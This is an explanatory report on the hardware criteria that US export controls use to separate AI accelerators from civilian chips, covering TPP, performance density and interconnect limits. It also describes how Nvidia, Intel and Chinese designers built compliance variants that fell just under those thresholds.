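# Hardware criteria for exempting civilian chips from limits on AI chips, and how designers have worked around them

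## What an exemption for civilian chips has to separate

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the matrix arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most accelerators go into data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of these chips to China, and some researchers have proposed an international agreement that would cap global production. Both kinds of limit need a test that separates accelerators from the chips in phones, PCs, game consoles, cars and scientific machines. A chip that passes the test is exempt from the limit.

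The US test dates from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that added entry 3A090 to the US export control list. BIS wanted to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance, and it defined the chips by technical figures rather than by name. Chip companies responded with compliance variants, which are versions of existing chips altered to fall just under a threshold. BIS then changed the criteria, and the companies changed the chips again.

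### Shared circuits and shared factories

No component is found only in AI accelerators, so the simplest test, checking for such a component, would not work. Matrix units, the circuits that multiply grids of numbers, are also in gaming cards, where they sharpen images, and in the neural processing units of phones, where they clean up photographs and transcribe speech. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips beside the processor in the same package, comes closer to distinguishing AI accelerators. But AMD put it in gaming cards from 2015, Intel has sold a server processor with it, and some accelerators don't use it. Even a dedicated chip-to-chip link doesn't prove that a chip is an AI accelerator, since Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020 had one.

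Gaming and data-centre cards sometimes use the same silicon. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card and its L40 data-centre card share a design of die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes Nvidia's leading gaming chips as "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its leading data-centre chips, and arguably better value. That judgement is weakest for links between chips, because current gaming cards connect to other chips only through the PC's ordinary expansion slot.

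Civilian chips and AI chips also share factories. Most chip companies own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, which makes chips for many customers on the same production lines. TSMC, the largest foundry, made the RTX 4090 and Nvidia's H100 accelerator on the same process node (a generation of manufacturing technology), and phone processors on closely related nodes. BIS noted in 2022 that the machines that make chips for communications, health care and transport can also make chips for weapons. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) assumes the same overlap, since it requires exporters to certify that chips for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for US users.

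### What training and running a model ask of a chip

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a chip multiplies incoming numbers by the weights and adds up the products. Each multiplication and addition to the running total is together called a multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in most designs each token takes about one multiply-accumulate per weight. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the chip also has to work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change.

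Training a model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, at six operations per weight per token. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so one H100 would need about 23 years at full speed. A thousand H100s would need a little over eight days if none ever had to wait for another.

In a common way of training a model, each chip processes its own share of the text, then waits for the corrections to the weights from all the chips to be combined before taking the next step. For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per correction, each chip produces 16 GB of corrections at every step. Large-scale training therefore depends on both arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

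Running the finished model, called inference, can be limited by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory, again 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. A card with a memory bandwidth of 1,000 GB per second, about what the RTX 4090 has, can do this at most about 60 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. If the chip handles many users at once, each read of the weights serves all of them, and arithmetic can become the bottleneck again. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, report rapid growth in computing and memory performance, and link demand for computing power to both training and inference.

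The number format affects how many calculations a chip's circuits can do per second and how many numbers its memory can hold. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. The 64-bit format, FP64, keeps about 16 decimal digits, and the 32-bit format about seven. Scientific simulations often need FP64 because they repeat a calculation millions of times and small rounding errors can build up. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors far better. Developers train them mostly in 16-bit formats and increasingly in 8-bit ones. One 16-bit format, BF16, keeps the range of a 32-bit number but gives up most of its digits. For inference, 8 bits are usually enough and 4 bits often are, although a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Software recovers part of the lost precision by storing a scaling factor for each small block of numbers.

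At 4 bits per weight, the example model shrinks from 16 GB to 4 GB, and the same card could read it 250 times a second. Shorter numbers also need smaller multipliers, so on many chips the operations per second roughly double each time the bit length halves. A chip's speed means little without the number format, which is why the US measure of throughput, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies operations per second by bit length.

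Civilian products draw on the same resources in different proportions:

| Product | Number formats it mostly uses | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator, for comparison | 16, 8 and 4 bits | Very high | Very fast for training |
| Gaming card or console | 32 bits for graphics, 16 and 8 for image sharpening | High | Slow |
| Phone or PC chip with a neural processing unit | 16, 8 and 4 bits for AI features | Low to moderate | Few or none |
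| Driver-assistance chip in a car | 16 and 8 bits | Moderate | Few |
| Scientific supercomputer | 64 bits, some 32 | Very high | Very fast |
| General server processor | Mixed, with much non-numerical work | Moderate | Moderate |
| Network switch | Hardly any arithmetic | Low | Very fast |

In every column, at least one civilian product is close to the accelerators. Phones resemble them in number formats, gaming cards in memory bandwidth, and scientific machines, many of which run on accelerators, in everything except their preference for 64-bit numbers. A threshold on one quantity will therefore exempt some civilian products and catch others, depending on the quantity chosen.

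The case in the last row came up early, when a commenter on the 2022 rule asked how to classify a part for a router or switch if the part reached the 3A090 limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router or switch as a computer. It based this answer on the product's purpose rather than on a measured figure.

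### The two errors and who pays for them

A test can wrongly restrict a civilian chip (over-capture) or wrongly exempt a chip that is useful for large-scale AI (a miss). Moving a threshold to reduce one error usually increases the other.

Over-capture means lost sales for the maker and delays, extra expense or no product at all for buyers. Nvidia's H20, an accelerator made to comply with the limits on sales to China, was not a civilian chip, but it gives an idea of what a maker can lose when controls are extended to a finished product. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and NVIDIA (2025) booked a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Shares in its suppliers also fell, according to Fortune (2025). Smaller firms can lose business even if none of their chips crosses a threshold. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned BIS that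 companies unable to understand such a complex rule would hold back legitimate exports to be safe. BIS disputed that the rule was so hard to understand, but it did simplify the calculations.

Wrongly exempting a chip harms whoever the limit is meant to protect, while the chip's maker gains a sale. This error is also harder to notice than wrongly restricting a chip, which brings complaints from named companies within weeks. A year after its first rule, BIS drew on press reports, public comments and intelligence to conclude that chips outside 3A090 could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside. An agency that listened only to complaints would probably drift towards a looser test than its aims call for.

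BIS accepted some over-capture to prevent misses when a commenter asked it to exempt civilian goods that contain a single 3A090 chip. It refused because exporters could then hide controlled chips inside larger products. BIS did the reverse for chips that makers neither design nor market for data centres, exempting those below a TPP of 4,800 so that the rule would not catch more and more ordinary chips over time. Above that line, an exporter of such a chip to China can notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer instead of applying for a full licence, which reduces the burden of over-capture but keeps the chip controlled.

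*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues for tolerating rules that miss some gaming cards. It reasons that people already own too many for a recall to be practical, so restricting new sales would hardly hinder a malicious buyer who needs relatively little computing. This argument is good for small users but weaker for a buyer who wants tens of thousands of cards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that effective pooling of gaming cards for training would pose "major problems" for verification, though it expects whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice large attempts.

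### Export controls and production caps

How much each error matters depends on the kind of limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats export controls and production caps as separate policies. Of the eight governance proposals it compares, three include export controls on AI chips and two include a production cap.

Under an export control, wrongly exempting an AI chip does harm only if the chip reaches a rival, so a sale to a laboratory in Texas does not matter. Wrongly restricting a civilian chip also does limited harm, because the maker can still sell it at home and to most allies, and can apply for a licence to sell it elsewhere. Under a production cap, the buyer's nationality is irrelevant. An AI chip exempted by mistake adds to the world's computing capacity without counting towards the total, and a civilian chip caught by mistake either uses up part of the allowance or never gets made.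 Phones and PCs sell in such large numbers that a mistake about one common design could overwhelm the count.

An export control has a gap that a production cap does not, since a rival may be able to use a chip without possessing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing or combining weaker chips, but provide no means of stopping either. Renting was legal for years because BIS had held since 2009 that remote use of a computer fell outside the export rules, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. BIS narrowed that position only in November 2026. A production cap would have counted those chips at the factory, provided the test recognised them as AI chips.

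Export controls and international agreements have begun to overlap. The January 2026 export rule includes a quota, under which an exporter must show that the total TPP of a given product sent to China and Macau stays within 50 percent of what US customers have received. Some proposals for international agreements, in turn, use criteria from the export rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adopts the US criteria "for the sake of simplicity" and leaves a proper definition of AI chips to later work. Criteria drafted to slow one country may not suit a worldwide count, where missing an AI chip or including a civilian one has different consequences than it does under export controls.

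### The US rules so far

The rules differ in legal form. The 2022 and 2023 rules set thresholds in 3A090 itself. In 2023 BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the interconnect criterion, but the revised thresholds contain none. The April 2025 change came as a notice to Nvidia, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* quotes the notice's wording from the company's statement. The January 2026 rule changed how BIS reviews licence applications but left the list alone. The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centres, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the thresholds for single chips. The same rule rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and that the table omits.

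| Date | Criterion added or dropped |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Added throughput and interconnect bandwidth; 3A090 covered only chips that reached both limits |
| October 2023 | Dropped interconnect bandwidth; added performance density (TPP per square millimetre of die) and a test of whether makers design or market the chip for data centres |
| April 2025 | Added memory bandwidth and brought back interconnect bandwidth, alone or combined, with the H20's own figures as the limit |
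| January 2026 | Added a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB per second, beside a TPP limit of 21,000, for case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau |
| November 2026 | Added a total of 12,000,000 TPP per data centre, or group of linked ones, for remote use by companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |

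## Total processing performance and performance density

Whether a data-centre chip falls under 3A090 depends on two calculated figures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that includes the entry's revised text, gives both formulas. BIS listed no change to either formula in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

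The entry covers any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit, so a maker cannot avoid it by renaming an accelerator. BIS's examples include graphics processors, neural processors, vision processors and field-programmable chips, whose circuits the customer can reconfigure.

### Calculating TPP

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Datasheets normally count them this way too, so their figures for TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second, on whole numbers or floating-point numbers) already include the 2. Total processing performance is then the published speed multiplied by the bit length.

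Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on ordinary matrices, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. The datasheet figure of 989.5 already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it only needs to be multiplied by 16. Applying the factor of 2 again would give 31,664, twice the correct TPP.

The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, so a circuit that multiplies a 4-bit weight by a 16-bit input counts as 16-bit. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32 bits counts as 8-bit, because the bit length of the running total doesn't matter.

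Multiplying by bit length lets one threshold apply to several number formats. The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is again 15,832. The 4,800 threshold corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, BIS uses the highest value.

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and so the same TPP. AMD gives the speed of its MI325X accelerator as 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 20,918. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names both the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips below its 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. The H200 is more than 5,000 below the limit, but the MI325X is only 82 below it, close enough that rounding matters.

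US tariff law also uses TPP. Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), a customs broker's form, describes a 25 percent duty on certain chips with a TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500. The H100 and H200 are in that range, although the duty also depends on memory bandwidth.

BIS adds up the TPPs of all the processing units on a chip, so a maker can't escape the limit by dividing an accelerator into smaller units on that chip. The sum is less straightforward for PC and phone chips, which combine several kinds of processor.

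The speed in the formula is a theoretical maximum, which BIS assumes equals the highest value in the manufacturer's literature. Real programs run slower, partly because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data. Using this maximum lets an exporter do the calculation without testing the chip, and prevents a manufacturer from lowering the result by supplying slow software. However, the calculation depends on the manufacturer reporting the speed honestly in the datasheet.

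For sales to China under the January 2026 policy, BIS also requires a US laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to test a sample from each shipment and confirm that its TPP and other specifications are no higher than the application states. This should expose a chip that is clearly faster than stated. The test is less reliable for detecting hidden capacity, because it measures the speed a chip reaches under particular conditions, while the legal figure is the chip's theoretical maximum.

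### Sparse figures and short number formats

For chips that process both sparse and dense matrices, BIS counts only dense throughput toward TPP, but datasheets often display the sparse figure most prominently. Many accelerators can skip some of the zeros in a matrix if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, which raises their throughput. The H100's sparse 16-bit throughput is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its dense throughput.

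Using the sparse figure by mistake would give the H100 a TPP of 31,664, the same result as counting the factor of 2 twice. It would also put the H200 far above the 21,000 limit. For a smaller chip, the error could change whether 3A090 applies. A gaming chip with 200 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 3,200, which is below the 4,800 threshold for chips outside data centres. Using a sparse figure of 400 trillion would give it a TPP of 6,400, which is above the threshold.

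The dense-only rule can also understate a chip's performance. A developer who prepares a model so that its zeros fit the required pattern gets some of the extra speed, but none of it counts towards TPP. BIS's choice still seems reasonable for measuring general capability, because many models don't have zeros in that pattern and forcing them into it can reduce accuracy.

Short number formats cause a different problem. TPP stays constant across formats only if speed exactly doubles each time the bit length halves, and some recent accelerators depart from that pattern:

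| Accelerator | Number format | Dense speed, trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 16 bits | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 8 bits | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 16 bits | About 1,300 | About 20,800 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 8 bits | About 5,000 | About 40,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 4 bits | About 15,000 | About 60,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 bits | About 5,000 | About 40,000 |
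| AMD MI355X | 6 bits | About 10,000 | About 60,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 4 bits | About 10,000 | About 40,000 |

Nvidia made Blackwell Ultra three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which raises its TPP by half. AMD's MI355X gets the same increase by processing 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, so the 6-bit format gives the higher TPP.

Both chips are far above every single-chip threshold, so the increase doesn't change their classification, but it could matter for a variant designed to comply with the limits. Suppose a maker cut Blackwell Ultra down to 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and kept the same proportions between formats. The chip's TPP would be 16,000 at 16 bits but 24,000 at 4 bits, and the higher value would put it over the 21,000 limit. The maker could get back under the limit by slowing the 4-bit mode by about an eighth, which wouldn't affect training in 16-bit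 or 8-bit formats.

The choice of format also affects totals for whole data centres. The November 2026 rule's data-centre threshold, 12,000,000 TPP according to Morrison Foerster, equals about 758 H100s. It equals about 200 Blackwell Ultra chips if their 4-bit speed sets the TPP, compared with 300 if their 8-bit speed did. In the 4-bit case, a data centre would reach the threshold with a third fewer chips, even if it used them only for 8-bit training.

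### Performance density and the bands of 3A090

Performance density is TPP divided by what BIS calls the applicable die area, in square millimetres. This area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, in which the part that carries current stands up from the silicon surface or runs through the gate that controls it. Chip factories have used these transistors in most advanced processes since the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 mm², so its performance density is about 19.4.

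BIS combines the two figures in four bands:

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The last band has no upper limit on TPP, but a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is already in 3A090.a. To send a data-centre chip to China, an exporter needs a full licence if the chip is in 3A090.a, but can use the 25-day notification procedure if it is in 3A090.b. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) states that approval is not automatic, because the agency also considers the quantity, the buyer and the intended use.

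For chips not designed or marketed for data centres, only the 4,800 TPP threshold matters, as it did for Nvidia's RTX 4090D gaming card. BIS therefore distinguishes gaming chips from AI accelerators by their intended market, not their density. For a data-centre chip, density determines how low its TPP must be for it to be exempt too.

BIS added a performance density criterion in October 2023 so that buyers couldn't replace one restricted chip with several smaller data-centre chips. The 2022 rule already had the 4,800 threshold, but a throughput limit alone is easy to get around this way. For example, a maker could divide the H100's design into quarters, each with a TPP of 3,958. Each quarter would be exempt if TPP were the only test, and four together would match the original's throughput.

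Dividing the design doesn't change its density, because throughput and area shrink together. Each quarter would still have a density of about 19.4, far above 5.92, so it would fall into 3A090.a. Density therefore measures how much arithmetic a design and its manufacturing process fit into each square millimetre, regardless of chip size.

National Law Review (2023) summarised the revised test as two parameters, either of which was enough to restrict a chip. The actual bands cover fewer small chips than this suggests, because density counts only at a TPP of 1,600 or more. Without that floor, a small, modern processor could be restricted for using its silicon efficiently, even if its total throughput was low.

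The floor also leaves part of the original workaround open. A chip one-tenth the size of an H100 would have a TPP of 1,583 and be exempt at any density. Ten such chips would match the H100's processing performance using the same total area of silicon. This is more awkward than before density was a criterion, when four chips just below the threshold were enough to match an H100. Ten chips need ten packages and ten sets of memory, and they have to exchange more data between packages. Whether this deters a buyer depends on the price of the chips and on how well the work can be split among them.

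The performance density threshold of 5.92 may be based on Nvidia's A100, the company's leading accelerator before the H100. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 mm², giving a density of about 6.04. Its TPP and density are slightly above the thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92, which suggests that BIS used it as a reference point.

### Lowering density with more silicon

Suppose a company designs a data-centre chip with 150 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second on a 400 mm² die. Its TPP is 2,400 and its density is 6.0, so it falls into 3A090.a even though its TPP is half the 4,800 threshold. The company can now change the area, the speed or both:

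| Version | TPP | Die area | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,400 | 400 mm² | 6.00 | 3A090.a |
| Slightly larger die | 2,400 | 410 mm² | 5.85 | 3A090.b |
| Much larger die | 2,400 | 750 mm² | 3.20 | 3A090.b |
| Much larger die, slightly slower | 2,399 | 750 mm² | Just under 3.20 | Exempt |
| Original speed, very large area | 2,400 | 1,501 mm² | Just under 1.60 | Exempt |

Adding 10 mm² of blank silicon would move the chip from a full licence requirement to the notification route. To avoid 3A090 altogether, the company could reduce the TPP by 1 and enlarge the die to 750 mm², with practically no loss of performance. If the TPP stayed at exactly 2,400, the die would have to be twice that size, because the density limit is lower in the band that starts at 2,400.

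Adding blank area to a die to lower its performance density uses more silicon. By a standard geometric estimate, a 300 mm wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm² but only about 70 of 750 mm², so the silicon for each chip would cost roughly twice as much. A manufacturing defect in the blank area does no harm, so the share of working dies should stay close to that of the smaller design.

Designers can use the extra area to improve the chip, which offsets some of the cost of lowering its density. They can fill the area with fast on-chip memory, which reduces the time that the arithmetic units spend waiting for data. Or they can add more arithmetic units and run them all at a lower clock speed. TPP stays the same, and the chip usually needs less power for the same work.

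A company that already has a large chip can instead disable part of it. The disabled circuits no longer contribute to TPP, but their area still counts in the density calculation. An 800 mm² die with enough matrix units disabled to lower its TPP to 2,399 has a density of 3.0 and is exempt. A fully working 400 mm² die with the same TPP has a density of 6.0 and needs a licence. Nvidia's H20 qualified for the exemption this way, with a TPP just under 2,400 on a die as large as the H100's.

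Disabling circuits on an existing chip saves the cost of designing a new one but leaves much of the chip unused. BIS asks for the maximum rate "theoretically possible" but doesn't explain how to treat circuits that a maker has switched off. On a strict reading, any circuit that a buyer could switch back on should count.

A single die can be no larger than about 858 mm², the most that the machines that print chips can expose at a time. Data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 need a total die area of between 1,500 and 3,000 mm² to be exempt, so they would have to combine several dies in a package. That is expensive, but companies already build accelerators of this size.

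Density limits still make it more expensive to assemble a large amount of computing power. Matching one H100 would take almost seven exempt chips with a TPP of 2,399 and a 750 mm² die, and about six times as much silicon. In practice, this penalty applies only to makers who want chips above the 1,600 TPP floor, because smaller chips can keep the H100's density.

### Industry's questions about die area

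The 2022 calculation had already drawn complaints about complexity, including the warning about companies holding back legitimate exports. One commenter told BIS that the rule affected tens of millions of components, products, programs and pieces of technology, each needing analysis or other handling. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees extensively before revising the parameters. The new density figure still raised further questions, because the area in the legal definition could differ from the area in a product's specification.

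BIS answered several questions about the revised rule in December 2023, about six weeks after it took effect. One was whether a "logic die" included the on-chip memory known as SRAM. BIS replied that exporters should count the whole die. This makes the area easier to measure, because nobody has to decide where the logic ends and the memory begins. It also means adding on-chip memory lowers a chip's performance density.

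Asked about dies on which only some parts use non-planar transistors, BIS said it knew of none and invited companies to send concrete examples. For packages that combine several small dies, or chiplets, it told exporters to count the logic chiplets with non-planar transistors and leave out those with planar ones. A maker therefore can't lower the density by adding a chiplet from an old planar process. But the formula counts a square millimetre of 16-nanometre silicon the same as one from the newest process, so adding a cheaper chiplet from an older non-planar process might lower the density.

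The definition also requires dividing by zero for a chip made entirely with planar transistors, because its applicable die area is zero. BIS doesn't explain how to handle this, but it probably matters little in practice because few planar chips are likely to reach a TPP of 1,600.

Companies asked whether chips with stacked dies should count the area of every layer or only the largest. BIS excluded high-bandwidth memory because it is not logic, but told exporters to count every layer when logic is stacked on logic. The MI325X has eight compute dies of roughly 115 mm² each, stacked on four base dies of roughly 370 mm² each that handle memory traffic and connections. Counting all twelve gives an area of about 2,400 mm² and a performance density of about 9, compared with about 23 if only the compute dies are counted. The MI325X is controlled either way because of its TPP, but a smaller chip with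 the same structure could fall into a different band depending on which dies are counted.

Exporters who don't design chips may not know a chip's performance density, because makers usually publish arithmetic speed but often don't publish die area. BIS told these exporters to authorise BIS to ask the designer for the density, and added that it would probably have the figure already. That works for a well-known Nvidia or AMD product, but it would be less reliable for a new chip from a small company, where BIS might have to depend on the designer's word.

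### What TPP leaves out

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 is more useful because it has more memory and higher memory bandwidth. The H100 has 80 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second, and the H200 has 141 GB at 4,800 GB per second. The H100 can read the weights of the earlier 16 GB example model about 209 times a second, and the H200 about 300 times. When memory bandwidth limits inference speed, the H200 can generate text over 40 percent faster. It can also hold a larger model without a second chip.

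BIS now asks for some of this missing information. Under the January 2026 policy, an applicant must report a chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth, in-package memory capacity, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The applicant must also explain any changes to the model's specifications since its launch. Only TPP and memory bandwidth have numerical limits for case-by-case review, but the other figures can help officials compare a compliance variant with the original.

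Neither TPP nor performance density measures power consumption, although electricity and cooling limit how many chips a data centre can run. If two chips have the same TPP but one needs half the power, a site with a fixed electricity supply can run about twice as many of the more efficient chip.

TPP also leaves out work other than multiply-accumulates. Language models, for example, need exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, and a chip that computes them slowly can leave its matrix units idle. Two chips with equal TPPs may also train a model at very different speeds if only one has mature programming tools. A regulator would struggle to include software quality in a threshold, since software can improve long after the chip is exported.

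Another weakness of adding up TPP across chips is that the total is the same whether or not the chips are connected. Ten exempt chips with a TPP of 1,583 each have the same total TPP as one H100, even if they are in ten different cities. TPP doesn't measure how fast they could exchange data during training.

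## Limits on interconnect speed: the A800 and H800

The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached both a throughput limit and a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. A month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a chip with the full throughput of a restricted accelerator but slower links.

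### Why training needs fast links and games don't

When every chip holds a full copy of the model, the chips only have to combine their corrections once per step. For the earlier example model with 8 billion weights, each chip contributes 16 GB. If eight chips combine their corrections by passing pieces around a ring, each chip sends about 28 GB and receives the same amount.

Developers split larger models across several chips because they don't fit on one. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB, and training needs several times that, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory. In tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every layer's matrices and computes part of each result, and the chips must add their parts together before the calculation can continue. A typical model of this size has 80 layers, each requiring four such exchanges, two in the forward pass and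 two in the backward pass. If eight chips process 8,192 tokens in a step, each chip sends about 75 GB.

| Chip | Link speed in each direction | Time to combine corrections, 8 billion weights | Time for exchanges, split model with 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 450 GB per second | 0.06 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| H800 | 200 GB per second | 0.14 seconds | 0.38 seconds |
| RTX 4090, through the expansion slot | 32 GB per second | 0.88 seconds | 2.35 seconds |

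Eight H100s need at least 0.43 seconds to do the arithmetic for the split model's step. Over links as slow as a gaming card's, the exchanges would take more than five times as long. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, a critique of the export controls, also write that communication drastically slows split training. They add that academic labs often look for the most memory per dollar, which lets them split a model across fewer chips.

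A game normally runs on a single graphics card, which receives textures and descriptions of the scene from the PC, draws the picture and sends it to the monitor. A 4K picture is about 33 MB, so 120 per second come to about 4 GB per second, and none of that goes to another graphics chip. BIS could therefore set an interconnect limit far above what a gaming PC needs and still cover the accelerators that companies link together for training.

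### The joint test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the interconnect limit at 600 GB per second and the throughput limit at 4,800, measured in bits × TOPS, the forerunner of TPP. Unlike TPP, this measure took the bit length from the longest input or output of an operation, so on a literal reading an 8-bit multiplication with a 32-bit result counted as 32-bit. Commenters complained that they could calculate it in several ways, so BIS rewrote it as TPP a year later.

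The 600 GB per second limit counted data moving in both directions over all of a chip's connections, including the expansion slot, but not traffic between the chip and its own working memory. BIS also counted any chip "programmable to have" such a rate, so a maker couldn't comply by slowing a fast chip with a software setting that the buyer could reverse.

A chip was restricted only if it reached both limits. This exempted network switches, which do hardly any arithmetic, and gaming cards, which have slow links. But it also meant that an accelerator maker had to get below only one limit, so a chip whose links ran at 599 GB per second was exempt however fast its arithmetic was.

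### The A800, the H800 and their imitators

Nvidia's A100 was just above the throughput limit, at 4,992, and its twelve links of 50 GB per second gave a total of exactly 600 GB per second. On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the rule, the US government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and the coming H100 to China. On 7 November Nvidia confirmed the A800 to Reuters, and said that production had begun in the third quarter and that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. The A800 has eight links instead of twelve. In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed the H800, a version of the H100 with its total link speed cut from 900 to 400 GB per second.

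Almost everything else that matters for AI stayed the same. The A800 kept the A100's memory and its 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. The server version of the H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit, although Nvidia also reduced its 64-bit performance. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the 2022 rule restricted supercomputers and large installations but not the performance of the processors that Chinese companies could buy.

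Intel did something similar with its Gaudi 2 accelerator. The version it launched in China in July 2023 has 21 Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits per second instead of 24. Adding the expansion slot to each chip's own links gives the totals that BIS compared with 600:

| Chip | Own links, GB per second | Expansion slot, GB per second | Total | Reached 600? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
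| Nvidia A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | Yes |
| Nvidia H800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | No |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 600 | 64 | 664 | Yes |
| Intel Gaudi 2, China version | 525 | 64 | 589 | No |

A 22nd port would have put the Chinese Gaudi 2 over the limit, at 614 GB per second, so Intel seems to have removed only as many ports as it had to. Nvidia left more room below the limit, since a ninth link would have brought the H800 to only 578 GB per second.

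Nvidia didn't report sales of the A800 and H800 separately, so the best public figures come from the press. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Nvidia said that month that China had historically accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. Sales of the two chips ended on 23 October 2023, when the US government told Nvidia that the revised licence requirements for its data-centre chips took effect immediately. By then the A800 had been on sale for about a year and the H800 for about seven months.

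Chinese designers slowed their links to keep access to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry they depended on, because the US rules also cover chips that foreign foundries make with US technology. According to Bloomberg, TSMC suspended production for the Shanghai company Biren in October 2022. Biren's BR100 had a throughput of about 16,000 on the BIS measure, slightly more than an H100. The Financial Times reported in November that Biren had lowered the transfer rate on its website by a tenth, from 640 to 576 GB per second, and that Alibaba was also altering a chip design to stay under the limits.

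A year later, BIS closed that route by adding Biren, fellow chip designer Moore Threads and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, its list of restricted organisations. DIGITIMES counted 13 additions. A foundry now needs a licence to supply these companies, whatever the chip's specifications.

### DeepSeek's training on H800s

The best-documented use of the H800 is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

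DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of the weights belong to small sub-networks called experts, and in each layer the model routes each token to 8 of 256. This reduces computation but adds communication between chips, because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. The data for every token had to travel to the chips with the right experts and back. Without countermeasures, the cluster would have spent about as long on communication as on computation.

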